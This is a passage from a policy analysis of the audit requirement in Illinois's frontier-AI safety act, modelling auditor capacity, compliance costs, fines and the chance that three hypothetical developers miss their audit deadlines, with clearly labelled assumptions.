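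The Act's independence rule could shrink the supply further. Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation. The Act allows payment for an audit but bars any other "financial interest" between the auditor and the company. It doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether a business partnership would disqualify Accenture. If it would, other large accounting and consulting firms with AI company partnerships could be ineligible too.

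### The objection that there is no standard

Two technology trade associations opposed the audit, saying companies can't comply with it. NetChoice's testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), argues that the bill requires audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" when none exist for frontier AI safety, and that no body certifies the auditors. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) makes the same case in partly identical wording, so the two are hardly independent evidence. CCIA wanted Illinois to first study whether qualified auditors exist, as Virginia has decided to do.

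They are right that no settled standard exists. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, makes a similar complaint about the White House Accord. Writing in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) worries that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor. Some standards are starting to appear. Desai points to a joint product from the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But the product doesn't test whether a developer follows its own framework.

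The claim that compliance is impossible is much weaker. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that they don't need to agree on what makes a model safe to check whether a company kept its promises. Some of Bos's testimony also addresses rules that are not in the final Act, such as a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk.

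Section 404 also began without an auditing standard, and companies still got audited, though compliance cost several times the forecast. The missing standard is therefore a good reason to widen the cost range, but not to assume that nobody will comply.

### When every developer wants the same auditors

Suppose six developers need an audit: two well prepared, two middling and two poorly prepared. Counting from January 2027, they are ready for an auditor after 8, 14 and 20 months respectively. Each of those periods includes six months of running the controls, so that the auditor has records to examine, and one month for the trial audit. No audit can start before January 2028, when the Illinois framework duty begins, and audit teams take developers in the order in which they are ready. (All of these figures are assumed.)

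| Qualified audit teams | Reports finished by end of 2028, if an audit takes 3 months | If it takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With one audit team and three-month audits, auditing the well-prepared and middling developers takes the whole year, and the two poorly prepared ones have to wait until 2029. A second team removes that delay. If audits take six months, a third team doesn't help, because the poorly prepared developers aren't ready until September 2028 and would finish in February 2029 however many auditors were free.

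Developers competing for one team would also bid up its fee, which wouldn't produce more audits in 2028. A rich but unprepared developer could waste the January slot by booking it and then not being ready.

### The three developers compared

The costs in the next table range from half the middle estimate to five times that estimate, which is the range that past errors suggest for a new kind of duty. The early dates apply if preparation takes 25% less time than planned, and the late dates apply if it takes 50% longer than planned and the audit lasts six months. The dates exclude time spent waiting for an auditor.

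| | Well prepared | Middling | Poorly prepared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Present | Partial | Missing | Assumed |
| Records | Partial | Missing | Missing | Assumed |
| Internal checking team | Present | Partial | Missing | Assumed |
| Secure access | Present | Present | Missing | Assumed |
| Trial audit | Missing | Missing | Missing | Assumed |
| One-time cost | $0.75 million | $1.6 million | $2.5 million | Calculated from assumed staffing |
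| Yearly cost | $1.25 million | $2.1 million | $3 million | Calculated; day rate sourced |
| First-year cost, middle | $2 million | $3.75 million | $5.5 million | Calculated |
| First-year cost, low to high | $1–10 million | $1.9–19 million | $2.8–28 million | Range based on past forecasts |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $5 billion | $600 million | Assumed |
| Middle cost as share of revenue | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.9% | Calculated |
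| Audit report, early | March 2028 | March 2028 | June 2028 | Calculated from assumed times |
| Audit report, middle | March 2028 | May 2028 | November 2028 | Calculated from assumed times |
| Audit report, late | June 2028 | March 2029 | December 2029 | Calculated from assumed times |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Sourced: the Act |
| **Chance of no report by end of 2028** | **5%** | **20%** | **72%** | Calculated from assumed chances |

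The chances in the last row rest on three further assumptions. The first two are a 20% chance that only one qualified team exists and a 30% chance that audits take six months. The third is the chance that a developer's own preparation runs late enough to miss the deadline, which is 5% for the well-prepared developer, 15% for the middling one and 50% for the poorly prepared one.

The poorly prepared developer finishes in time only if there are at least two teams, audits take three months and its preparation stays on schedule. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%, so it has a 72% chance of missing the date. The middling developer can still finish in time with either a single team or long audits, but not both, so its chance of finishing in time is 0.94 × 0.85, or about 80%.

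These percentages look more exact than they are. The ranking of the three developers is much more reliable than the percentages, but even the ranking depends on honest scoring.

The costs shown cover everything each developer must spend to comply, including spending that other commitments may already require. California already requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and the Accord's signatories have promised internal checking teams. If the poorly prepared developer needs its controls, records and checking team for those reasons anyway, the audit duty adds only the cost of the secure access, the trial and the audit itself, which is $2 million in the first year instead of $5.5 million.

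### Comparing the cost with the fine

That smaller sum is also what a developer would save by skipping the audit. The other two developers would each save $1.25 million, since both already have secure access. All three would therefore save more in the first year than the $1 million maximum fine, so skipping the audit would be cheaper that year even if a fine were certain.

The maximum fine is $3 million from the second violation onward. A developer that skipped the first audit and may skip the next still faces the same start-up costs. The fine alone would then make the audit worthwhile if the chance of paying the maximum were above about 42% for the better-prepared developers, or two-thirds for the poorly prepared one. A missing audit would be easy to notice because no report would appear, but it is uncertain whether the attorney general would sue and how large a fine a court would set.

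Deliberate refusal still seems unlikely among the leading companies. The sums are tiny compared with their revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill. The percentages in the table therefore reflect lateness caused by limited capacity, not refusal. An assessor with evidence that a developer intended to refuse would have to raise that developer's percentage.

A poorly prepared developer could also invite the auditor in early 2028 with few records to show and receive a critical report on time. The Act fines a company for failing to have an audit, but not for receiving an unfavorable one. However, Cooley warns that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators," since they expose gaps between policy and practice, and the state can separately fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer with serious problems might therefore prefer to have its audit late.

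### The assumption that matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them deserve more research.

| Changed assumption | Middling | Poorly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 72% |
| At least two qualified teams | 15% | 65% |
| Only one qualified team | 40% | 100% |
| Audits always take 3 months | 15% | 60% |
| Audits always take 6 months | 32% | 100% |
| Preparation stays on schedule | 6% | 44% |
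| Signing a contract with an auditor in 2028 is enough | 5% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |

The result depends most on how the deadline is interpreted. If "annually retain" means only that the developer must sign a contract during the year, almost any developer can comply, and the poorly prepared developer's chance of failure falls from 72% to about 10%. Illinois could remove most of this uncertainty by saying when it expects a finished report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, which could also settle how long audits need to be.

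Audit fees hardly affect the forecast. Doubling the auditors' daily rate would add $1 million to each developer's first-year cost, including the trial, but no developer in the example is late because it can't afford an auditor. An assessor with an extra week should use it to ask evaluators how many audits they could staff in 2028.

### Objections to assessing developers this way

The assessment is difficult because developers keep most of the necessary information secret. They have some reason to. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But the state could ask whether a developer has signed an auditor, how many of its controls have a named owner, and how many months of records it holds. An assessor doesn't need model weights or research plans.

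The Act partly addresses this by exempting unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from public-records requests. However, it lets developers redact the copies they give the state, and it doesn't require them to answer questions about readiness. The agency would have to ask developers to volunteer the information, or the legislature would have to amend the Act and extend the exemption to developers' answers.

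Developers might also exaggerate their costs to win a delay. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking for records instead of forecasts: the contract with the auditor, payroll for the checking team, and the date of the trial audit. Records also guard against honest underestimates, like those of the companies that misjudged their section 404 costs.

A harder problem is that six or so companies are too few to show whether those given a 20% chance of missing the deadline miss it about 20% of the time. Assessors can start building a track record by publishing their forecasts in advance and scoring them afterwards. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a missed deadline as 1 and a met one as 0. Lower scores are better. If only the poorly prepared developer in the example were late, the forecasts would score (0.05² + 0.20²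 + 0.28²) ÷ 3 = 0.04. Forecasting 50% for all three would score 0.25.

Other duties can supply more cases. Each large developer in Illinois will normally have eight dated tasks a year. These are four summaries of internal-use risk, a framework review, an audit, the publication of the audit's results and a renewed disclosure statement. Six developers would give 48 forecasts a year. These would not be 48 independent tests, because a badly run company may miss several deadlines for the same reason, and a shortage of auditors could make everyone late at once. Publishing a forecast that a developer will be late may also prompt it to act, as the railroad regulator's at-risk list may have done, and a useful warning would then look like a wrong forecast. Assessors could avoid this for some forecasts by keeping them sealed until the deadline has passed.

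Finally, the requirements will change before 2028. The Act lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent, and that document must include comparable audits. None exists yet, but one could replace the whole Illinois procedure. The amount of work may also change. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports a projection of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each would need a transparency report for the auditor to check. Those numbers are doubtful because Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold.

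An assessor should therefore date every score and redo the assessment when the state issues guidance, a developer rewrites its framework, or a new audit firm enters the market. Most of the earlier work can be reused. If Illinois announced that it expected reports by June 30, 2028, the scores and costs for the three developers would stay the same, but the poorly prepared developer, which isn't ready for an auditor until September, would almost certainly miss the date.
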